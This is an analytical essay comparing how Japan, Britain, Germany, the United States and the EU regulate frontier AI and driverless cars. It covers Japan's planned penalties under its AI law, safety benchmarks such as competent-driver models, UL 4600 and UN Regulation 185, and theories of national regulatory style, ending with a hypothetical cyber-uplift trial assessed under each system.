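In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group recorded that some companies had refused to cooperate with an inquiry under the AI Promotion Act. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports that the group did not name them, so they may have been Japanese or foreign. The 2024 panel had wanted legal rules where voluntary action could not be expected, and the refusals gave the government examples of such cases.

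The working group's outline would add a second layer to the Act:

| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's duty | Cooperate with government measures | Also take measures to keep certain powerful AI services safe |
| Information | The government studies incidents | Companies report serious harm and answer official demands for information |
| Government's response | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
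| Penalty | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order |

The new duties would apply to powerful AI that could play a central part in cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, nuclear or similar weapons, or serious disruption caused by its own unexpected behaviour. They would also cover foreign services with enough users in Japan. The working group still thinks it would be wrong to regulate AI development and use in general.

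It also calls for "indirect" penalties. Suppose a model helps criminals to attack a hospital because its developer neglected an obvious safeguard. Officials would demand a report, recommend a better safeguard and, if necessary, order the developer to adopt it. Under the new rules, they could penalise the developer only for withholding the report or disobeying the order, not for the neglect itself. Under Britain's general duty, by contrast, an employer can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonably practicable precautions, even if no inspector has asked for them.

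Under the Japanese version, companies have a chance to correct mistakes and do not have to guess in advance what a court will find reasonable. But it does little to punish a developer whose first mistake is a catastrophe. Its value depends on officials noticing a problem early enough to ask about it.

Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a model's release, and wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer owned by SoftBank, warned that rules that did not cover foreign services would disadvantage domestic companies. OpenAI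 and Sakana AI also submitted papers, but the government did not publish them.

A serious drawback of Google's narrower reporting rule is that a developer could report only harm in Japan without disclosing an escape during testing in California. Such a near miss often reveals the same fault as a disaster. The outline refers to reports of serious harm, but would also let officials demand information when they think such harm is likely.

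On 27 November the government's AI panel presented an outline of the bill. According to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), which carries a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press, the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The government wants to finish the bill soon and send it to parliament. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports planned fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and prison terms of up to a year. A fine of that size would be small for a leading AI company, so the prison terms and the publicity may matter more.

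The working group's outline did not specify how capable a model must be to fall under the law, or which measures would be enough. In June, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council urged a general move from detailed specifications to rules based on performance, with stricter rules where the risks justify them (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*). For frontier AI, such rules would require a reliable way to measure performance, which no country has yet.

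The working group also wants a larger role for the Japan AI Safety Institute, which already evaluates models. The institute could agree with developers on the tests and safeguards the government will expect, much as the ministry and the scooter makers agreed on a charging limit. But OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer ignore the government's requests for information.

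## Driverless cars: one technology under four approval systems

Driverless cars depend on machine learning, as frontier AI does, but the authorities that decide whether to allow them on the road have regulated cars for decades. A company might want to run a driverless electric taxi in one city in each of the four countries. Even after the car has passed the usual tests of its brakes, lights and airbags, the company still has to persuade someone that the car can drive itself.

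### Britain: a careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates three stages of oversight. An authority first approves the vehicle's design. The transport secretary then authorises the vehicle if satisfied that it can travel "autonomously", "safely" and "legally". Once it is in service, a regulator monitors it and can enforce the rules. A company that carries passengers with nobody in charge on board also needs an operator's licence.

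The Act leaves the meaning of "safely" to a statement of safety principles, which must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, proposes ten principles, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to the emergency services. It sets no numerical target, because British fleets will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results.

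Some people had told the department that this standard was too low. It replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, who may be distracted or drunk. That is a fair answer, but examiners still have to decide what such a driver would do. For cars that keep themselves in lane, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment for automated vehicles.

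The company cannot yet apply for full authorisation, and the department still has to consult on how authorisation will work. A pilot programme started in the spring, according to Future Transport-News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

If the taxi injures a cyclist, its insurer normally pays first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. Under the 2024 Act, independent inspectors can investigate, and the regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. Giving false or misleading information about safety is a crime, although a company can defend itself by proving it took reasonable precautions.

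### Germany: two approvals and a supervisor

Germany was the first country to regulate the approval of automated vehicles for its home market. A 2021 law allows driverless vehicles to operate in defined areas, and a 2022 ordinance sets out the details. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and an authority in the state where it will operate approves the area. The maker gives the KBA a description of what the vehicle does, a safety concept, test evidence and a declaration that the vehicle meets the law's requirements.

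The taxi also needs "technical supervision" by a person who can switch off its driving system remotely but need not watch it all the time. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, for example, the taxi can propose crossing a solid line to pass it, and the supervisor can approve.

The ordinance's safety threshold is confusing. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) identifies three versions of it. One clause forbids the vehicle to endanger life and limb at all. Another allows the general risk typical of local traffic. A third, on test cases, calls for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

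Taken literally, the first clause would keep every vehicle off the road. A German court would probably not read it that way, given what the Kalkar judgment said about residual risk. But Nolte and colleagues point out that a company may need a lawsuit to settle what the ordinance means.

After a crash, the taxi's registered keeper is liable even when not at fault, and the KBA can demand the data the taxi recorded. The KBA must revoke the permit if it becomes apparent that danger to people "cannot be ruled out", another clause that nobody can apply literally.

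### The United States: federal labels and state permits

American car makers certify their vehicles against federal standards that contain no test of driving ability. NHTSA has invited makers of driverless cars to submit safety self-assessments for nearly a decade. It neither approves nor comments on them, according to the law firm Covington's analysis *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), and companies have tended to send general descriptions of their products.

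Federal oversight therefore mostly starts after something goes wrong. Companies must report some crashes to NHTSA within five days and other crashes of driverless cars monthly. If NHTSA then seeks a recall, the remedy for a driverless car is often a software update. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recently recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

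States decide whether the taxi may operate on their roads. Under rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, the company must first test with a safety driver and then without one, for at least 50,000 miles each, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary traffic would cause an average of 0.0012 deaths over those 100,000 miles. The tests can reveal that a taxi often ignores school buses, but they give almost no information about how often it will kill someone.

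The company must also submit "a comprehensive description of a safety case". California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the rules, requires this to cover failures of the electronics, the limits of a system that is working as designed, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. The department reviews the submission, with outside experts if it wishes, and must be satisfied that the taxi poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. A separate state agency regulates the taxi service itself.

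On paper this is close to what HSE does for oil platforms, but it has two weaknesses. First, the application fee is $3,275, which would not pay for many days of an expert's time. Second, the company must apply again before making any of seven kinds of change, such as raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or running on different days of the week, but the list does not include new versions of the driving software. A new version may change the taxi's behaviour far more than a change of operating days would.

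California can restrict or suspend a permit, and did so under its earlier rules. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over, which is normally sensible after a crash, and the car dragged her about six metres. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

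### Japan: a ministry and the police

Japan has allowed driverless cars since April 2023. The transport ministry first checks the driving system and sets the conditions in which it may operate, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. The company running the service must then give the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, a plan that covers the route, the staff and what they will do after an accident. The commission consults the local mayor before it grants a permit. The company must also appoint someone to supervise the vehicle, on board or remotely.

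The ministry's 2018 safety guideline is administrative guidance, so it does not bind the company. Its long-term aim is a society in which automated driving causes no deaths or injuries. It sets a more achievable goal for an individual vehicle, which is to cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable injury accidents within its operating conditions.

The first service to get such a permit used small electric carts in Eiheiji, a town in central Japan. They drove at up to 12 km/h along a path, following a cable buried in it. In October 2023 one of them bumped into a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for more than four months while engineers improved the carts' ability to recognise bicycles. The carts were much slower than a city taxi, and the same stoppage would have been much more expensive for a fleet of thousands.

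If the taxi injures someone in Japan, the company has to send staff to the scene and inform the police, and the commission can suspend or revoke its permit.

| | What the company hands over | Who reads it | Threshold | After a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (planned) | Evidence for design approval and for the self-driving test | Approval authority, then the transport secretary | A careful and competent human driver | Independent investigation, fines or suspension |
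| Germany | Description of functions, safety concept, test evidence | The KBA; a state authority for the area | Three conflicting versions | KBA can demand data and revoke the permit |
| United States, federal | The maker's own certification | Nobody before sale | Vehicle standards, with none for driving ability | Crash report, possible recall, lawsuits |
| California | Description of a safety case, test data | The DMV, sometimes with outside experts | No "unreasonable risk" | Restricted or suspended permit |
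| Japan | Technical documents, then an operating plan | The transport ministry, then the public safety commission | No foreseeable and preventable injury accident | Police inquiry, suspended or revoked permit |

### The competent driver in numbers

Judging what is "preventable" requires a benchmark, and Japanese experts supplied one for UN Regulation 157. The regulation covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over, so it does not apply to the taxi. But it shows how an engineer can calculate what a competent driver would be able to do.

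The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. If the automated car is travelling at 108 km/h when a car doing 72 km/h moves into its lane, the gap between them closes at 10 metres per second.

| What the model driver does | Time | How much the gap shrinks |
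|---|---|---|
| Recognises the danger | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Builds up to full braking | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | About 2.8 s | About 21 m |

If the gap was 25 metres when the other car began to move over, the model driver would avoid a collision, so the automated car must too. If the gap was 15 metres, the model driver would hit the other car with a speed difference of about 33 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable. A machine that started braking after half a second could avoid that collision because it would need only 14.5 metres. The regulation acknowledges that automated cars can prevent some collisions that people can't, but the benchmark does not require them to.

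The model also describes competence better than care. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the model driver needs about 33 metres to stop and would hit the child at 48 km/h. At 30 km/h the same driver stops in under 17 metres. A careful driver would have slowed down on seeing the parked vans, before the child appeared. A reaction-time model leaves out that decision, which matters more for a city taxi than for a car on a motorway.

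### The positive risk balance

In 2017, a German ethics commission held that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, a standard it called a positive balance of risks. The test is based on total harm across all crashes, so a driverless taxi might cause a few crashes that any person would have avoided and still pass because it avoids the crashes that drunk drivers cause.

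Proving a positive balance takes a great deal of driving. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet that killed nobody would still need to drive for about 30 million hours to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below that figure. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 10 hours a day, would take just over eight years to reach that total, and the company would surely have replaced the software by then.

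Less serious crashes are more common than fatal ones, so they can show sooner whether driverless cars are safer. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research which found that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This is good evidence that at least one company's cars are safer than average drivers on the roads they use, but weak evidence about deaths, because ordinary American traffic would have caused only about 0.7 deaths over the same distance. The department also notes that other companies' cars may perform differently.

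Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group of road users to another. If driverless taxis cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 60 a year but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30, pedestrians would have good reason to object even though the overall balance was positive. Under the draft British principles, makers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The German commission's balance would need a similar limit.

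### Metrics, checklists and definitions

Nolte and colleagues, most of them engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, describe two ways to make such rules concrete. A regulator can give manufacturers metrics and checklists, or define "safety" and "risk" clearly and leave more of the proof to the manufacturers. They concentrate on the second because people who agree that a car must be "safe" may mean different things by the word.

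The German ordinance shows how a fixed numerical limit can cause problems. It sets a minimum time to collision of three seconds at junctions, so if a car is approaching at 50 km/h, a driverless taxi may pull out only when that car is more than about 42 metres away. In heavy traffic the taxi might wait a very long time for such a gap, but the ordinance also forbids it to impede the traffic behind it.

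A maker can depart from the three-second requirement if it carries out a systematic safety evaluation, and compliance with ISO 26262 is sufficient under the ordinance. But ISO 26262 covers faulty electronics. A taxi that misjudges a gap may have no fault, and that hazard falls under a different standard, ISO 21448. The maker could therefore satisfy the ordinance without assessing the risk of such misjudgments.

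California used to make companies report every time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles instead.

Nolte and colleagues found the British Act's idea of acceptable safety the most consistent of those they compared, but cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions because Britain had not yet written the detailed rules. The Act may look consistent partly because there were no specific requirements, such as a three-second rule, for its general standard of "careful and competent" driving to contradict. People in the British government's own workshops often found that standard ambiguous.

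Their most useful recommendation is that regulators should encourage developers to record why they made each trade-off. An engineer who lets the taxi pull out into a 2.5-second gap would have to explain what this does for traffic and why the extra risk is acceptable, and that explanation belongs in a safety case.

### UL 4600 and the United Nations rules

The best-known standard for such a safety case is UL 4600, published in 2020 by UL, an American safety-testing organisation founded in 1894. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard requires a safety case and lists a very large number of topics that the safety case must address, such as unusual road users and bad maintenance. It sets no pass mark for driving, but it requires an independent assessment of the case.

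UL 4600 also requires the company to track whether its claims stay true, much as a Japanese D-Case does. Suppose the company claims in its safety case that the taxi fails to notice a cyclist at most once in 100,000 encounters, and the fleet then records three failures in its first 50,000. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more failures would be only about 1.4 percent, so the company should revise the argument and probably modify the taxi.

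California did not make UL 4600, a voluntary standard, compulsory. Commenters complained, according to Covington, that the state was asking for more than the standard's definition of a safety case, but the DMV rejected the objection. It reasoned that no single standard covers all of automated driving, so each maker should state which standards and methods it used. Not mandating a single standard is unusual in a country where states turned the ASME boiler code into law.

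The United Nations rules go further. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, listed as UN Regulation 185 in the vehicle rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), requires a safety case, which the Department for Transport describes as a structured case "with claims, arguments and evidence". The maker must also have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor its vehicles in service. A driverless taxi must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

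UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Regulation 185 is more likely to take effect in early 2027, the date given by the British government, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation of this kind.

Japan, which supplied the precise model driver in Regulation 157, helped lead the work on the new rules. Its representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A fixed set of tests could not cover everything a taxi meets in a city. But two approval authorities could now read the same safety case and disagree, and under UN rules a country that applies the regulation normally has to accept an approval granted by another. A maker might therefore apply to the authority that is easiest to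 persuade. PIP's history with its certifier suggests that somebody should check for this.

The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation, mainly for countries such as the United States, Canada and China that do not use the UN's system of mutual approvals. It too requires "a comprehensive safety case", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed both sets of rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

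American federal law would need to change before NHTSA could use safety cases in the same way. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require makers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It advanced in a House committee in February by 12 votes to 11 (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected in testimony that makers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely (quoted in Smart Cities Dive). Writing a safety case may still improve the maker's thinking, but if it stays in the maker's files, no regulator will find the mistakes in it until after a crash. By mid-June the committee had approved a broader vehicle bill without any major provisions on driverless cars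 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

NHTSA is working on tests of driving behaviour. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, Claims Journal reports. A test of whether a driverless taxi stops for a school bus would fit the 1966 car-safety law much better than a rule requiring the manufacturer to argue convincingly that the taxi is safe.

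## Does engineering tradition explain how countries assure AI?

To assure AI, Germany works with European standards, Japan with official guidance, the United States with company promises and lawsuits, and Britain with research on safety cases. Each approach resembles something the country did earlier with dangerous machines, but such resemblances are easy to find in hindsight. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) reviews eight theories and notes that the explanation depends strongly on which one is applied.

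American officials set a separate limit for each pesticide in drinking water after weighing toxicology, costs and health benefits, while the EU applies the same limit, 0.1 micrograms per litre, to almost all pesticides. National culture could explain this difference, but so could disagreement among experts about what the evidence shows or how much risk is acceptable.

### A hypothesis that could fail

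The claim that engineering tradition explains how countries assure AI is useful only if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. If tradition matters, one prediction is that lawmakers will reuse their country's older forms of assurance even where these suit AI badly, since any country might copy a form that fits well. Another is that some of the people, institutions or ideas that shaped the older rules will also shape the AI rules. These could include a standards body, an inspectorate, a university group or a legal concept such as the presumption of conformity.

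The hypothesis is weaker if the four countries' AI rules resemble one another more than they resemble each country's own rules for boilers. It is also weaker if something simpler, such as EU membership, predicts the differences between countries as well as engineering tradition does.

### Three accounts of national style

The political scientist David Vogel compared British and American environmental policy in *National Styles of Regulation* (1986). Melnick's *Exceptional Regulation* (1986) counts the book among several that found American regulation far stricter and more adversarial than Western Europe's. *Environmental Enforcement*, an article comparing the two countries, says British officials had a long tradition of cooperating with industry.

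The difference in strictness did not last. In a later paper, *The new politics of risk regulation in Europe*, Vogel reports that since the mid-1980s many European consumer and environmental rules have become stricter than American ones. European regulation also became more contentious and more marked by suspicion of science, much as American regulation had been earlier. A national style that can change this much within a generation is a weak basis for predicting how strict a country will be about AI.

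A country's procedures for regulating may last longer than the strictness of its rules. Robert Kagan, a political scientist at Berkeley, calls the American procedure "adversarial legalism", meaning that people make policy and settle disputes through legal contests dominated by the parties and their lawyers. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, a 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, Kagan says the main cause is mistrust of government bureaucracy. Americans who distrust officials want courts to check them, and often want the right to enforce the rules themselves.

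In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, Dutch workers had five to ten times the American rate of asbestos-related disease, according to Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters*. Yet they filed fewer than ten lawsuits over it between 1981 and 1991, while Americans had filed about 200,000 claims by 1992. The United States had roughly 17 times as many people, but that explains very little of the gap. Sick Dutch workers relied on a public compensation programme instead of suing.

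Each of the ten case studies in Kagan and Axelrad's book examines a multinational company doing the same kind of business in the United States and at least one other rich democracy. Most found that the American style raised costs and lengthened delays, often without protecting the public better. Much of this evidence came from company officials, who know their legal costs but have a less clear view of the accidents that lawsuits prevent.

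Kagan's account fits California's case against OpenAI well. It is less useful for telling the other three countries apart, because it groups Western Europe and Japan together as places where officials and experts decide after consulting business leaders.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and policy at Harvard, does distinguish between European countries. Her *Civic Epistemologies* defines its title term as the ways a public expects the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge. Her *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* argues that Britain has historically trusted experienced public servants, while Germany trusts expert bodies that represent the main groups in society. American officials prefer formal calculations, partly because courts can overturn decisions that look arbitrary.

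*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) compares how Germany, Britain and the United States regulated an earlier new technology, biotechnology. It describes a German law of 1990 that let doctors create only as many embryos as they would implant, and never more than three. Britain set up an expert authority to license clinics and embryo research. In the United States, private clinics largely decided which services to offer, and courts handled the resulting disputes. Jasanoff summarises the three approaches as innovation regulated by law, by experts and by the market.

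Engineering tradition predicts that Germany would have a detailed AI law and the United States would have a market with lawsuits, which is roughly what happened. It also predicts that Britain would have an expert body that licenses models. Britain has the experts, at AISI, but has not given them the power to license anything.

Public trust can also change quickly. British experts wrongly predicted that mad cow disease would not spread to people, and after they were shown to be wrong in 1996, the public turned against genetically modified food. The government had to include more people in its decisions. An AI disaster could likewise make a country's old style of regulation useless for predicting its next one.

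*Varieties of Risk Regulation in Europe* (Rothstein, Demeritt and colleagues, 2019) compared workplace safety regulation in Britain, which openly weighs safety against cost, with regulation in Germany, France and the Netherlands. It found no systematic difference in strictness, because all four countries make such trade-offs. They differed in how openly they did so and how they justified it. Tradition may therefore influence how an engineer has to argue that a machine is safe without much affecting how safe the machine must be.

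### A survey of air traffic staff

Most of this research consists of case studies, but Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, surveyed 13,616 air traffic management staff in 21 European countries. They compared the answers with each country's score for uncertainty avoidance, which is roughly how uncomfortable people feel in new or ambiguous situations. Safety culture scores were lower in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance.

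*Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015), a companion study, surveyed staff in 17 countries on, for example, whether managers act on safety concerns and whether people who raise them get a reputation as troublemakers. Scores were highest in Northern Europe and lowest in Southern Europe. Noort and colleagues suggest that people who dislike uncertainty may rely more on protocols and worry more about reporting incidents.

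Air traffic control suits this comparison because its national services are closely connected and share many European standards, so differences in formal rules are a less likely explanation than in most industries. But uncertainty avoidance has only one value per country, so the comparison has only 21 data points, and a simple correlation would have to exceed about 0.43 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Neighbouring countries also resemble each other in wealth and history, so they are not fully independent cases.

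The national scores also have problems. They come from the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Clahsen and colleagues point out that his original data came from the staff of one multinational company between 1967 and 1973. The safety scores measure opinions, not accident rates. *Safety culture and power* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with a similar number of staff, looked at rank as well as nationality, since a junior controller may find it harder than a manager to challenge a bad decision.

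The survey is decent evidence that people in different countries describe safety at work differently. It did not cover what proof a regulator should demand, and using it to predict that gives a wrong answer. On Hofstede's scale of discomfort with uncertainty, Britain scores 35, the United States 46, Germany 65 and Japan 92. If such discomfort produced strict rules, Japan should have the strictest AI law of the four, but the law it passed has no penalties.

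Noort and colleagues also warn that comparing scores across countries will consistently make those with high uncertainty avoidance look worse. The same caution applies to AI incident reports. A country with few reports may have careful developers, or it may have employees who are afraid to report.

### What crossed over to AI

Germany fits the hypothesis best. DIN works through CEN and CENELEC on the AI standards, the TÜV companies have their own AI laboratory, and the presumption of conformity now applies to hiring software as it did to pressure vessels. Using standards to show conformity suits AI poorly, as the delays to the standards showed, but lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules instead of abandoning the method. The EU did not extend it to the most capable models, for which it relies on a voluntary Code of Practice and requires no certificate.

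The United States carried its reliance on courts and self-certification over to AI, but not its detailed rules. The federal government's informal power to take models offline looks more like Japanese administrative guidance than American regulation.

Japan's ministries began with guidance, as the hypothesis predicts, and planned penalties only after companies refused to answer questions. But the government's AI guidelines do not require a D-Case, even though the method was developed in Japan and suits the problem. If engineering tradition had a strong influence, D-Case should have been one of the first things to carry over to AI.

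In these three countries, legal and administrative habits carried over to AI better than engineering methods did. One reason may be that a prosecutor can apply an old public nuisance law to almost anything, while engineering methods need evidence, such as failure rates, that AI developers often don't have.

By contrast, Britain's engineering method, the safety case, reached AI without the legal system that enforced it. Few of the engineers who already used the method helped bring it over. AI researchers introduced it to their field, and the York engineers joined later as critics.

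Engineering methods also spread between countries fairly easily. The American standard UL 4600 and the German-led ISO 26262 both require a safety case, so the use of safety cases in AI is, on its own, weak evidence of British influence.

### Rival explanations

A country that hosts the leading developers has more to lose from strict rules. Jasanoff gives the similar example of acid rain, which the United States and Britain were slower to control than Canada and Norway, where much of their pollution landed. Having less to lose could explain why the EU, with few leading AI developers, has the most demanding law. But California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has passed a binding law and sued OpenAI. Japan, like the EU, has few leading developers, yet it began with one of the lightest laws.

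EU membership explains most of the difference between Germany and Britain. When Britain was a member, the vast majority of its new safety regulations came from EU directives, according to McFarlane's *The Impact of International Safety Regulation on the Delivery of Military Capability*. Britain left in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Had it stayed, a British hiring tool would need a CE mark, like a German one. France has a different regulatory history from Germany's but is subject to the same Act.

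German tradition may still have influenced the European method, since Germany used a similar one first. But that influence would help explain what all EU members do, rather than what sets Germany apart. Some German work on AI also looks less typical of that tradition. The Fraunhofer catalogue, for example, resembles a British safety case.

Party politics predicts the lawsuits and investigations poorly. California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican attorney general both sued OpenAI, and Alabama's Republican attorney general issued a subpoena. Action by officials of both parties supports Kagan better than the California case alone. Party explains more about Washington, where a Republican president wants the courts to strike down state AI laws, although nearly every senator of either party had voted against banning such laws. In Britain, neither Conservative nor Labour governments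 have passed a law on frontier AI safety.

Governments also fear losing investment. Japan wanted to be the friendliest country for AI, and British ministers worried about growth. This probably explains why both countries avoided heavy legal duties, but not why Japan wrote guidance while Britain funded research on safety cases. The fear may be exaggerated. Kagan and Axelrad cite studies in which environmental rules had little or no effect on companies' production decisions, and they consider labour costs and taxes far more important. But an AI company can withdraw from a country more easily than a chemical company can move a factory, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

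For frontier AI, the strongest rival explanation is that the technology is new. No regulator knows which threshold to set, so each has to rely on tests and explanations from the developers. The European Code, SB 53 and the planned Japanese law all involve reports from developers, and each is more like the other two than like its own jurisdiction's rules for steel tanks. Companies have good reason to encourage this similarity, because it lets them reuse the same documents. One consultant told Kagan and Axelrad's researchers in 1996 that probably 75 percent of big American firms already made their foreign subsidiaries match the environmental performance of their American plants.

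A shared document can still lead to different practices. *The good government* (Lahusen, 2000) argues that when cooperation between regulators and companies became fashionable in environmental policy, Britain, France, Germany and the United States each organised it in their own way. Countries could likewise develop different practices around AI safety reports once officials have had several years to read them.

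The type of risk also affects how countries assure AI. The EU AI Act borrows from product safety law, but proposals about catastrophic AI risks mostly borrow from nuclear governance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. In any country, people will look for a certificate if they think of AI as a faulty product and a licence if they think of it as a reactor.

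### One claim in four systems

Suppose a developer claims that "this model does not give novices serious help with cyberattacks". Developers can probably no longer support this claim for the strongest models, so this example assumes a model trained on very little computer code but large enough to fall under the European and Californian rules.

The developer gives 200 novices one day to break into a practice network, and half of them can use the model. Of the 100 with the model, 16 succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without it. The developer has defined "serious help" as raising the success rate by at least 10 percentage points, so the measured increase of 6 points is below the threshold. But the trial is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +15 points, so the model might give no help at all, or enough to count as serious.

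The table covers only rules that already exist.

| | Proof required for this claim | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, under EU law | A developer that signed the Code must explain why the risk is acceptable, including its safety margins | The AI Office can investigate and fine, but does not approve models before release |
| Britain | None | AISI can test the model if the developer agrees |
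| United States (California) | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The attorney general can sue |
| Japan | None in any set form, though companies must cooperate with government measures | Ministries can give guidance |

We can only infer how officials and courts would judge this trial. In Europe, the AI Office would probably object to the lack of a margin, since the upper end of the interval is above the developer's own threshold. If the success rates stayed the same, a trial with about 540 people in each group would narrow the interval to 4 points either side, and its upper end would only just reach 10. In the German tradition, a standard would normally set the threshold and the size of the trial, but there is no harmonised standard for this.

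A British assessor who treated the claim like one about an oil platform would question whether the trial predicts real crime. Volunteers who spend a day on a practice network are a poor substitute for a criminal who has a grudge and six months to plan, and recruiting more of them would not help. The developer would need other evidence, perhaps from longer trials or studies of real attacks, although for now it could release the model without answering the objection.

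SB 53 may not cover the claim, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks a model carries out itself but not help it gives a human attacker. If the developer's own framework covers such help, the developer has to follow that framework. This model would pass under a framework that compares only the measured scores.

An American court might examine the trial's results only after a novice had used the model to attack a hospital, for example. The hospital would normally have to show that the attack would more likely than not have failed without the model. In the trial, 16 novices succeeded with the model and about 10 would have succeeded without it, so only about 6 of the 16, or 38 percent, needed it. That is not enough by itself, but the hospital's lawyers could also demand the attacker's chat logs and any internal emails about the upper end of the interval. The logs might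 show where the attacker got stuck and how the model helped.

In Japan, officials would probably bring several developers together to agree on a common trial. A company that ran that trial and stayed below the agreed threshold would have a good chance of satisfying officials, even if the uncertainty interval around its result was wide. Under the planned law, officials could also demand the full results, but the developers would still have helped decide what counts as serious help.
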